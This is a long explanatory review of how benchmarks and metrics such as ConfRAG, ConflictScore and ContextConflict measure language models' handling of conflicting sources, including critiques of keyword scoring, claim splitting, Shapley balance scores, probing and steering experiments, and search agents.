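The volunteers matched only about half of the reference answers. They had read the pages, knew how many answers to find, and usually came close to the reference groups, so many of their unmatched answers were probably right but did not contain a keyword. The remaining failures may come from real mistakes or from reference groups that the volunteers had reason to reject. Nobody has published a manual grading of their answers, so it is unclear how common each cause is.

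The paper's example about children and electronic devices shows how keyword scoring can mark a right answer wrong. The keywords for the view that children are more susceptible to radiation are "children", "radiation" and "electronic devices". The answer "Yes, kids absorb more of it than adults" contains none of these, so it scores zero.

The same list can also accept a wrong answer. "No, children are not at greater risk" contains "children", so it matches the list for "yes". The list for the opposing view includes "cancer". A model could answer "No, children are not at greater risk" for one group and "There is no proven link to cancer" for the other, and get full marks for coverage without ever stating the case for "yes". The prompt used to create the lists included a warning against overly generic words, but some evidently remained.

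Earlier work found similar problems with simpler questions. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo and Dziri, 2023) found that more than half of the failures of text matching were answers that meant the same as the reference. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, an exact-match rule rejected "2-6" because the model had used a dash instead of a hyphen. Matching only part of a text can cause the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Pham and Tran report a case in which it gave a score of 48.9, against 19.2 under strict matching.

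An LLM judge would probably grade answers more accurately than ConfRAG's keyword rule. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic grades with human ones on 1,288 short answers. The correlation was 0.22 for exact matching and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. ConfRAG's rule is more lenient than exact matching, and its answers are longer, so neither figure applies directly. Having an LLM judge and a person regrade the volunteers' answers would show how many the keyword rule wrongly rejected.

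### How much of the gap remains

A careful reader can thus be expected to score about 0.5 on answer coverage. A model that writes full sentences may score higher than a person who writes a few words, because a longer answer has more chances to include a keyword. GPT-4.1's 0.448 is 0.062 below the volunteers' score, which has a margin of error of about 0.06 because they answered only 150 questions, while the models answered the full set. This gap is little evidence that GPT-4.1 found fewer of the answers than people did. Claude's shortfall of 0.148 is harder to attribute to chance, although differences in wording could still explain some of it.

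The grouping scores are better evidence because they do not depend on keywords. After allowing for invalid outputs, GPT-4.1 still scored lower than the volunteers on questions with two groups, at about 0.56 compared with 0.64, and about the same as them on questions with three or four. Claude scored about 0.44 on questions with two groups, clearly worse than the volunteers.

The largest relative gap between the volunteers and the models is in the reasons they gave. Dividing reason coverage by answer coverage roughly scores the reasons behind each matched answer, without the effect of missed answers. The volunteers scored 0.54, GPT-4.1 0.35 and Claude 0.31. These models may have explained the sources' positions less well, but they may also have worded the reasons differently or listed too many.

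### Equal credit for unequal evidence

None of the three scores reflects which answer has better support. In the example about children and radiation, the reference has eight pages for "yes" and one for "no", but both answers count equally. The model that extracted the answers also rated each page's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, but the scores don't use those ratings. The scores also don't measure whether a page contains the reason a model attributes to it.

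As with the CONFLICTS rule for disputed questions, a model could get full marks without mentioning that one answer about dairy cites medical studies and the other relies on a campaign group's page. Yuan and colleagues warn that grouping viewpoints could "simulate balanced debate" where scientists agree. They recommend using the benchmark with information about how reliable each source is.

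## ConflictScore: counting one-sided claims in long answers

ConfRAG needs a reference list of answers for every question, so an evaluator can't use it to grade a report on a new subject. The usual method for long answers needs no such list. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic claims, short statements that each give one piece of information. It then checks each claim against a trusted source and reports the share that the source supports.

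FActScore assumes that its source is consistent. Min and colleagues state this assumption and warn against using FActScore with documents that often conflict. They tested it on biographies checked against Wikipedia, where the assumption is mostly reasonable. With web search results, two pages may support a claim while two others contradict it. FActScore has no rule for handling this, so a judge that looks for support will find some and pass the claim. The outdated count of 258 astronauts passed the grounding test in CONFLICTS for the same reason.

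A later metric, VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), partly avoids the problem. The researchers defined a separate label for claims that some search results support and others contradict. Annotators gave it to only 7 of 320 claims, and the researchers then merged it into "unsupported". A disputed claim therefore fails, but the score doesn't distinguish it from an invented one. VeriScore is still in use, for example as the main metric in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

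Checking each claim alone can also miss errors in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men named Dick Hanley, one in American football and one in swimming. The paragraph can score 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other.

### Three steps and two scores

The metric that Liu, Halfaker and colleagues introduced in *ConflictScore* (June 2026) keeps the documents separate. It has three steps:

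1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A language model compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program combines the labels into two scores.

If *s* documents support a claim and *c* documents contradict it, the scores are:

- ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) = the share of claims for which *s* and *c* are both at least 1
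- ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) = the average of *c* / (*s* + *c*) across all claims

Lower scores are better for both. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, which is meant to reward qualified statements. For example, the search assistant Perplexity said that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. Two of the retrieved documents supported that claim and two contradicted it. All four would support a claim that also mentioned exceptions, such as people with severe allergies.

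### Scoring an answer by hand

Suppose a model has four documents about the imaginary Orrin Museum and writes: "The museum opened in 1931. Orrin painted its most famous portrait, which shows her sister." The table shows the labels for the three claims.

| Claim | Museum guide | First historian | Second historian | Newspaper | *c* / (*s* + *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | Supports | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Supports | 0 |
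| Orrin painted the portrait | Supports | Supports | Contradicts | Irrelevant | 1/3 |
| The portrait shows Orrin's sister | Supports | Contradicts | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 1/2 |

Two of the three claims have documents on both sides, so CS-C is 0.67. CS-R is (0 + 1/3 + 1/2) / 3, or 0.28. If one supporting document were enough, as in the usual reading of FActScore, the answer would score 100%.

Suppose the model rewrites the second claim as "Two sources attribute the portrait to Orrin, but a third attributes it to a pupil." The guide and the first historian support the first half, and the second historian supports the rest. No document counts as contradicting the claim, so both scores improve.

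But the model that splits the answer may turn the new sentence into two claims, "Orrin painted the portrait" and "A pupil painted the portrait". Each claim would then have some documents that support it and others that contradict it.

| Answer | Claims | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| With the qualification, kept as one claim | 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| With the qualification, split into two claims | 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

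The same rewritten answer can therefore score much better or worse than the original, depending only on how the model splits it. When the model splits an answer into two opposite claims, their ratios always add up to 1, so they average 0.5. An answer that gives only the majority view gets a ratio below 0.5, so CS-R can favour it over an answer that honestly reports both sides.

Adding undisputed background to an answer also lowers both scores. A claim that every document contradicts raises CS-R but doesn't count as a conflict in CS-C, so an answer made up entirely of such claims would get a perfect CS-C of zero. Evaluators still need a separate check for unsupported claims. The metric can also encourage needless hedging, since stating a correct opening date raises both scores if a single blog gives the wrong one.

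### How well it detects conflicts

To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 examples has one claim and several documents, and the task is to decide whether some documents support the claim and others contradict it. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Source of the examples | Type of conflict | Conflicts | Conflicts found | Examples without a conflict | False alarms |
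|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Planted false passages | 424 | 91% | 374 | 0% |
| MacNoise | Planted false passages | 210 | 91% | 200 | 5% |
| AmbigDocs | Shared names | 291 | 84% | 360 | 0% |
| ConflictingQA | Differing opinions | 355 | 94% | 79 | 16% |
| All | | 1,280 | 90% | 1,013 | 2% |

Overall, 98% of the conflicts Gemini reported were real according to the reference labels (precision 0.98), and it found 90% of the labelled conflicts (recall 0.90). GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar overall results.

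Precision was high partly because most of the examples without a conflict were easy. Outside ConflictingQA, each had one supporting passage and two random passages from other questions. ConflictingQA's examples without a conflict use real web pages about the same question, and Gemini wrongly flagged a conflict in 13 of these 79 examples and Claude Haiku in 23. If only one claim in four were disputed, Gemini's rates on ConflictingQA would give a precision of about 0.65. This estimate is rough because 79 examples are few, but it is probably closer to what a user of the metric would see.

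ConflictBench also counts documents about different people with the same name as conflicting, whereas CONFLICTS treats them as complementary.

Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors and found that 28 came from faulty reference labels, including answers that had gone out of date. If the sample is typical, Gemini's true accuracy is higher than the published 93%. But the researchers checked only cases where Gemini and the labels disagreed. Some labels may also be wrong where they agreed, and correcting those would lower Gemini's accuracy.

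Another 11 errors involved documents that contradicted themselves. One web page says that cats may be able to read human emotions, then concludes that there is no scientific evidence for it. The reference label is "support" and Gemini's was "contradict", but neither describes a page that presents both sides. ConfRAG excludes such pages, while ConflictScore requires a single label for each. Of the remaining errors, six were faulty inferences and five came from confusing one person or thing with another.

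ConflictBench supplies a ready-made claim with every example, so it doesn't test how well a model splits an answer into claims. It also doesn't test whether a lower CS-C or CS-R means an answer handles disagreement better. The researchers compared the rule on partial support with a stricter one on 100 examples, and accuracy was 92% and 93%, respectively. But most of the claims were simple statements, so the comparison shows little about how the rule treats qualified ones.

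### Asking for a balanced report

Liu and colleagues then used the metric to compare three models on 100 disputed questions from ConflictingQA. They turned each question into a request for a three-paragraph report on its main subject and gave the models the conflicting web passages. For example, a question about whether infinite scrolling is good web design would become a request for a report on infinite scrolling.

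The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. The balanced prompt told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives. The detailed prompt also told it to attribute information to its sources and avoid definite claims unless the sources agreed. Each cell in the table gives CS-C, then CS-R.

| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 / 0.146 | 0.504 / 0.142 | 0.502 / 0.141 |
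| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 / 0.152 | 0.510 / 0.145 | 0.512 / 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 / 0.171 | 0.520 / 0.164 | 0.558 / 0.185 |

The instructions hardly changed the scores. The largest improvement in CS-C was 0.018, and the detailed prompt made Qwen3's scores worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often commit to one side even when told to be balanced, though they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive. They did not score any human-written reports, so it is unclear how low a well-balanced report could score.

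They suggest that the metric may be part of the problem. If a model follows the detailed prompt and writes "A reports X; B reports Y", the splitting step can turn that into two one-sided claims, as in the museum example. This is plausible because the splitting prompt asks for "each separate claim" and doesn't tell the model to keep qualifications or attributions.

The published averages allow a rough check of this explanation. If the detailed prompt had produced many pairs of opposite claims, the share of contradicting documents for each disputed claim should have moved towards 0.5. Dividing CS-R by CS-C gives an approximate upper limit for that share. This limit stayed between 0.28 and 0.29 for both GPT models under all three prompts, and rose from 0.32 to 0.33 for Qwen3 with the detailed prompt. Splitting may therefore explain a little of Qwen3's worse score, but the ratios give no sign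 that the GPT models wrote more of these pairs.

The splitting step could still have hidden an improvement in another way. If it reduced "some sources suggest X" to "X", a cautious report would get the same score as a confident one. Comparing the reports with the extracted claims would show how often that happened.

Other evidence suggests that models do often fail to mention conflicts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models a document that contradicted something in their memory, then had a judge read each model's short explanation of its answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and the full GPT-5.4 did so most often. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation. These conflicts were with the model's memory rather than between passages, so the rate may differ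 for reports. But claim splitting cannot explain the omissions, because the judge read each explanation as a whole.

### How finely to split an answer

Splitting long sentences into separate claims can help a model find errors it would otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a three-part scientific claim, where the evidence supports two parts and contradicts the third. A model marked the whole claim as supported, but found the false part after the claim was split. Keeping sentences whole would make this problem worse in ConflictScore, because support for any part of a claim counts as support.

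Splitting an answer too finely removes context that affects whether a claim is true. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since even "California implemented a plastic bag ban" contains the claim that California exists. They used four methods to extract claims from a chatbot's answers, then checked each claim against search results, both as extracted and with its missing context restored. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of the claims, depending on the method and search engine. These were ordinary fact checks, and the rate could be higher for reports about disputes, where attributions and qualifications matter more.

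A possible compromise is to split a sentence but keep its qualifications attached. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a basic fact with details such as its date, place or source, and scores each part separately. For example, it could attach "according to the second historian" to "a pupil painted the portrait". On 157 biographies, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two earlier methods were. The test used Wikipedia as the reference, so it doesn't show how well the approach works when documents conflict.

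Another option is to treat an attribution as a claim about what someone said, as the extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does. "The second historian attributes the portrait to a pupil" is true even if the first historian disagrees. But writers often cite a source to persuade the reader that a claim is true, and *FactAppeal* (2025), a study of news articles, found it difficult to separate these cases from reports of what someone said. A model could also avoid a penalty under this rule by attributing every sentence to sources on one side.

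Judging the whole answer avoids that loophole. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it includes at least one statement for and one against. The paper tested deep research systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports, in August 2025, and between 54.7% and 94.8% of their answers were one-sided. An answer of the form "A reports X; B reports Y" would pass this test, but so would a long argument for one side with a single sentence for the other.

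The test also doesn't check whether the system's own sources disagree. The judge in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) first checks whether the sources conflict, then whether the answer reflects that. Using a judge like this alongside ConflictScore would help show when a poor score comes from the splitting step rather than the report. Liu and colleagues didn't give their reports a second score of this kind, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the instructions made the reports more balanced.

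### Giving the conflicts back to the model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether telling a model about conflicts could improve its answers. They used the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Each model first chose an answer using ten documents from Google Search. If ConflictScore found a conflict, the model then received its original answer, the disputed claim and the conflicting evidence, and chose again.

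For comparison, the researchers also ran a single prompt that warned about contradictions but didn't identify any. In the table, the first three columns of figures give accuracy on all the questions, while the last two cover only questions where ConflictScore found a conflict.

| Model | Plain prompt | General warning | After feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
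| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5 of 171 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 (37%) | 8 of 207 (3.9%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 (64%) | 7 of 182 (3.8%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 (49%) | 3 of 184 (1.6%) |

Feedback improved accuracy in all four models, by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points over the plain prompt and 0.8 to 2.2 points over the general warning. The models corrected many more answers than they spoiled, so they were not simply switching to the other option whenever someone questioned their choice. The paper's text reports harm rates below 3%, but its figures show higher rates for two models.

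It is less clear that the conflict signal caused the improvement. Models given the general warning had one attempt, while models given feedback had a second attempt and advice to consider each source's reliability and date. In a fairer comparison, the models would have reconsidered the same questions with the same advice but without the conflict details.

The signal also did little to identify wrong answers in three of the models. Their error rates on questions with a detected conflict were within about 1.5 percentage points of their error rates on all questions, so much of their improvement may have come from having another chance to read the evidence. Gemini, by contrast, was wrong on 23% of the questions with a detected conflict and 15% of all questions.

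Feedback corrected the model's answer to a question about the biggest university in "the country" from the University of Phoenix to "It depends on which country you are in". In another case, the model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After feedback, it accepted the claim in four documents that chewing was illegal too, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt to put accuracy before agreement with the majority.

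With only two options, a model can report a disagreement only if one of the options does. The experiment therefore tests whether feedback helps models choose correctly, not whether it makes them more open about conflicts. The paper does include an example of feedback making a model more open. The model had answered that the internet protocol IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than its predecessor, a claim that one document supported and five contradicted. After feedback, it described IPv6's security advantages but noted that the protection depends on how people configure it. The second answer is much better, but a single example doesn't show how often feedback has this effect.

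### Cost and unequal sources

ConflictScore can take a lot of computation because it compares every claim with every document. An answer with 20 claims and 10 documents needs 200 comparisons. In the DeepTRACE tests, GPT-5's deep research answers averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources, which would require roughly 2,600 comparisons per answer. Liu and colleagues needed about six hours to run Claude Haiku 4.5 on ConflictBench, where each example has only one claim.

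They suggest checking only the most important claims or skipping the splitting step, but both lose detail. Showing the judge all the documents at once would also be faster, but they warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictions, which is the problem the metric was meant to solve.

The scores also give every document equal weight. A conspiracy website can cause a well-established claim to be counted as conflicting, and several copies of one page count as separate evidence. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate the documents' trustworthiness before it reconsidered its TruthfulQA answers. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer. The scores do not measure how evenly an answer uses its sources, which is one of the aims of the ContextConflict dataset.

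ConflictScore can detect only disagreements among the documents it receives. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report can have accurate citations and still rely on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. If a search returned only pages that favoured one view, a completely one-sided report could get zero, the best possible score.

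## ContextConflict: six kinds of disagreement in one dataset

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces the ContextConflict dataset, partly to measure how much of an answer comes from each source, which ConflictScore does not do. Its 5,781 samples cover six types of disagreement. The first three types in the table have one right answer, and the other three need a balanced summary.

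| Type | How the passages differ | What the model should do | Samples | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some are false | Give the true answer | 1,004 | 37.1% |
| Inferential | They lead to different conclusions | Work out which conclusion holds | 787 | 25.4% |
| Temporal | Each is true for its own time | Give the answer for the date in the question | 960 | 93.5% |
| Ambiguity | They describe different things with one name | Cover each and point out the shared name | 1,000 | 0% |
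| Granularity | They give compatible answers in more or less detail | Combine them and say that they are compatible | 1,020 | 7.4% |
| Perspective | They take incompatible positions | Present every position without favouring one | 1,010 | 49.5% |

The inferential type has no counterpart in the CONFLICTS categories, and Cattan and colleagues don't treat a difference in detail as a conflict.

Like WikiContradict, the dataset includes both explicit conflicts, as when one statement calls a policy beneficial and another calls it harmful, and implicit ones, which here take at least two steps of inference to spot. For example, one question asks which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. The first passage places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second, dated December 2038, celebrates his 14 years at Macquarie University in Sydney. The reader has to subtract 14 from 2038,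 see that he arrived in 2024, and conclude that he was at Macquarie in 2030. (The question loosely treats working at a university as attending it.)

The samples come from ten existing datasets. GPT-5 helped the researchers add conflicting passages or dates to about 30% of the samples, and they left the rest unchanged. The unchanged samples are not necessarily natural, because the paper lists two of the source datasets, AmbigDocs and ConflictBank, as synthetic.

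### Accuracy when one answer is right

Yang and colleagues tested seven models. The table gives the accuracy of the three best known, all from 2025.

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |

The temporal scores depend on dates that the researchers added. Without them, many questions would have had no defensible answer. Plenty of real web pages have no date, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model would notice that an undated page is old. The instructions for writing the questions also allowed questions about years before or after every date in the passages. When the year is after the last date, a reader can only assume that nothing has changed since. Two people checked each sample with added dates, which should have removed the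 worst cases.

The misinformation scores probably depend a good deal on the models' memory. For the science questions, GPT-5 wrote false evidence to match the real evidence in style, tone and complexity. In one sample, a real finding that the drug metformin helps reverse lung fibrosis in mice appears with two generated statements that drugs of this kind don't work. None of the three includes the name of a journal or an author. As with many of the planted answers in RAMDocs, a reader can't tell from the passages which side is right, and the scoring doesn't accept an answer that reports the conflict.

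Gemini may have scored low because it relied more on the passages. They supported 89.9% of the claims in its answers in the misinformation category, the highest share of any model, but its accuracy was only 38.6%. GPT-5 had the best accuracy, but it had also generated much of the false evidence, and nobody has tested whether that helped it.

Some of the inferential labels are open to question. In one sample, the model must judge whether the statement that the Czech conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music is true, false or uncertain, and it is told to answer "uncertain" only if different pieces of evidence lead to conflicting results. The added evidence is that people who write music textbooks are often enthusiastic about music, but a scholar of chant may have historical or religious motives. The official answer is "uncertain". The evidence is inconclusive, but the two statements don't contradict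 each other, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have no suitable option.

It is also unclear how many of the errors come from the conflicts, because Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same questions without them. Logic puzzles and medical cases can be hard even when the evidence agrees. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. They gave models text alongside facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short triples such as "Roma, filmed in, Mexico City". On 802 questions that either source could answer, GPT-5.1 matched the reference answer 87% of the time when the sources agreed, 52% when the text was false and 32% when the triples were false. The average of the last two scores, 42%, is about what the model would have got by picking a source at random. It seems to have favoured the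 triples without being able to tell which source was right.

### Measuring balance with Shapley values

Accuracy doesn't apply to the three summary types, so Yang and colleagues score how evenly an answer draws on its passages. They borrow the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who contributed to it. Here the players are the passages:

1. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, reads the question and one set of passages, then calculates how likely it would be to write the answer under test. It does this for every possible set, including the empty one.
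2. A passage's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises that likelihood, over every order in which one could add the passages.
3. Negative values count as zero, and the rest become shares that add up to 100%.
4. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes, turns the shares into one score. Equal shares score 0, and an answer that draws on a single passage scores 100.

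Lower scores are therefore better. One question asks what Peter Cusack is known for, and its two passages describe a musician and a rugby league player. Suppose an answer mentions both men but says more about the musician, and the small model gives these likelihoods (the numbers are invented):

| Passages supplied | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 |
| Musician | −2.0 |
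| Rugby player | −2.6 |
| Both | −1.8 |

The musician's passage raises the figure by 1.0 if added first and by 0.8 if added second, so its value is the average, 0.9. The rugby player's passage raises it by 0.4 or 0.2, so its value is 0.3. Their shares of the total are 75% and 25%. With two passages, the score is the difference between the shares, here 50.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 20 and 34 on the three summary types. With four passages, a score of about 35 could mean shares of 45%, 25%, 18% and 12%.

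Two people rated how much each passage contributed to 108 answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between the two raters, and 0.52 and 0.50 between the automatic score and each rater. The automatic score therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is only moderately. The human ratings also made the answers look more balanced. On perspective questions, Claude scored 13 by the human ratings, which cover only a sample, and 31 by the automatic measure. Part of this gap may be due to the rating scale, which ran from 1 to 5 and so gave some credit even to passages that the answer ignored.

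Asking a model which passage it relied on would probably be less accurate, though simpler. Naphade had Llama 3.1 70B name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the correct document on 26% of 200 questions.

The score measures balance between passages rather than positions. If five passages favour longer school days and one opposes them, a perfect score requires the answer to draw five times as much on the first side. An answer that confused the two Peter Cusacks, treating the musician and the rugby player as one person, could also score well, since it would use both passages. One of the prompts asked for two or three sentences, which leaves little room to cover six passages.

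Still, the balance score can show that a well-supported answer comes mainly from one passage, which a check for unsupported claims misses. On perspective questions, the passages supported 92.5% of the claims made by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. That was the highest share of the seven models, but the model's balance score of 34.5 was the second worst.

### The preference for earlier evidence

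The passage that contributed most was usually the first. The table gives its average share in answers by Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the share it would have if all passages contributed equally.

| Type | First passage | Equal share, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 69.0% | 34% |
| Granularity | 38.4% | 19% |
| Perspective | 35.0% | 22% |

All seven models favoured earlier passages. The first passage might have been the most useful, so Yang and colleagues also shuffled the order. "Evidence 1" still had the largest share, at 59%, 35% and 47% for Llama. Yang and colleagues don't say whether that label means the passage now in first place or the one that was originally first. If it means the original passage, the result would point to its content rather than its position. The small scoring model may also favour early text, which would inflate the first passage's share.

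A simpler experiment in *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gives firmer evidence. It gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Every model was more accurate when the correct page came first. Average accuracy was 82.5% in that order and 71.4% in the other. Swapping the pages changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. Only the order can explain the difference, because the content was identical.

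Not all models show this preference. On HoH, GPT-4o and Qwen 7B did better when the newest passage came last. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on short documents about invented people and events. When the prompt contained all the evidence, putting a document with the wrong answer first had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

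Order mattered much more when the models had to search for the documents and open them. Moving the wrong document above the right one on the first page of results made nine models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. But the two set-ups weren't equally hard. In the published example, three of the five documents in the full prompt supported the right answer, while the results page had one document for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Order couldn't have affected a model that simply followed the majority in the full prompt, but it could have on the results page.

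### Signs of conflict inside the model

The gap between recognising a conflict and reporting it also appears when the conflict is between instructions rather than passages. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with two incompatible personas. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but in only 22% when not asked.

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in the activations of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers paired every conflicting sample with a consistent version and trained a linear probe at each layer, without changing the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations (Di Cicco, 2026, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States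 Before Generation*).

Each probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random conflicting sample higher than a random consistent one, so guessing would give 0.5. In Llama's middle and later layers, the probes' AUC was above 0.85 for most types of conflict, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The signal was weaker for implicit conflicts. For news articles that differed only in emphasis and choice of facts, the AUC for Llama stayed close to chance.

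These results show that the activations contain enough information to tell the two sets of prompts apart, but not that the information is about disagreement. The researchers made the consistent versions mostly by removing passages, such as the false ones or those about the second Peter Cusack, so the conflicting prompts were longer and had more passages. A probe could have relied on either difference. The poor result for news articles suggests that length wasn't always enough to tell the prompts apart, but the paper reports no control for length.

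Di Cicco tested whether prompt length explained a probe's success at predicting whether a model's code would work. The probe had an AUC of 0.88, and prompt length alone gave 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.84, so most of its success had another source. But *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that input format alone was enough for a probe to separate types of reasoning perfectly. For ContextConflict, a fairer comparison would replace each conflicting passage with one of the same length that agrees with the others.

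Even if a probe detects conflict, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into thousands of smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with only 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe. Yang and colleagues ran no such test on their conflict signal. They also didn't check whether the answers to the same samples mentioned the conflict, so their experiment doesn't directly show a model detecting a conflict without mentioning it.

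### Steering the model towards all the passages

The researchers tried to counter the preference for early passages by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes. To calculate the vector, they recorded the activations for each passage alone, averaged them, and compared that average with the activations for all the passages together. The combined activations were closer to those for the first passage, so the vector pointed from the combined activations back towards the average. Calculating it required no extra training or labelled answers.

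The table compares this method with context-aware steering, an existing method that makes a model rely more on its documents in general. Higher accuracy and lower balance scores are better.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: none | Context-aware | New method | GPT-OSS-20B: none | Context-aware | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, temporal | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |
| Accuracy, misinformation | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
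| Accuracy, inferential | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| Balance, ambiguity | 41.5 | 35.7 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 28.8 |
| Balance, granularity | 34.4 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Balance, perspective | 36.9 | 33.5 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |

The new method improved every score except GPT-OSS-20B's balance on granularity. Yang and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the preference for early passages hinders models in resolving conflicts. Context-aware steering gives reason to doubt this, because it doesn't target that preference and still produced 15 of Llama's 19 points of improvement on temporal questions. It is also unclear why drawing more evenly on true and false passages would help a model reject the false ones. The vector may also have other effects, since it points from prompts with several passages towards prompts with one.

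Steering can raise a score without improving a model's reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) steered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that never recognised certain logical contradictions, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 0% to 100%. But the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions the model already answered well, because it mainly pushed the model to answer "contradiction". ContextConflict's questions have more varied answers, so a push toward one word couldn't explain all of the gains from steering on that dataset.

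Researchers also can't always use a signal they find in a model's activations to steer the model. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right but had answered wrongly after long reasoning. The model's activations contained a weak but reliable signal of these questions, but none of 29 ways of steering with it meaningfully changed accuracy on 1,273 questions.

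Yang and colleagues could run a check like Yuan and Vlachos's with the data they already have, by steering the models on the consistent versions of their samples. If accuracy rose as much there as on the conflicting versions, the method would be improving the models' answers in general, not their handling of disagreement.

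## SealQA and DRNoise: search agents whose sources disagree

A search agent is a language model that looks for its own evidence by writing queries, reading the results and deciding each time whether to search again or answer. In most of the tests described so far, the model received a fixed set of passages, and if those didn't settle a disagreement, the best it could do was report it. A search agent can look for more evidence to settle it. If two pages give different opening years for the imaginary Orrin Museum, for example, it can look for the museum's own archive. But it can also stop at a travel blog with the wrong year and never find out that other sources disagree.

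Search agents often stop too early. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four sets of about 100 search questions each and had GPT-5 label the main error in each run. An agent using GPT-5 mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 20 to 75 runs per set. MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for search, did so in 1 to 12, and on the two hardest sets its most common error was writing poor queries. The labels are strict, since at least 16 of the 75 early stops still ended with the right answer.

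### Questions that models had already failed

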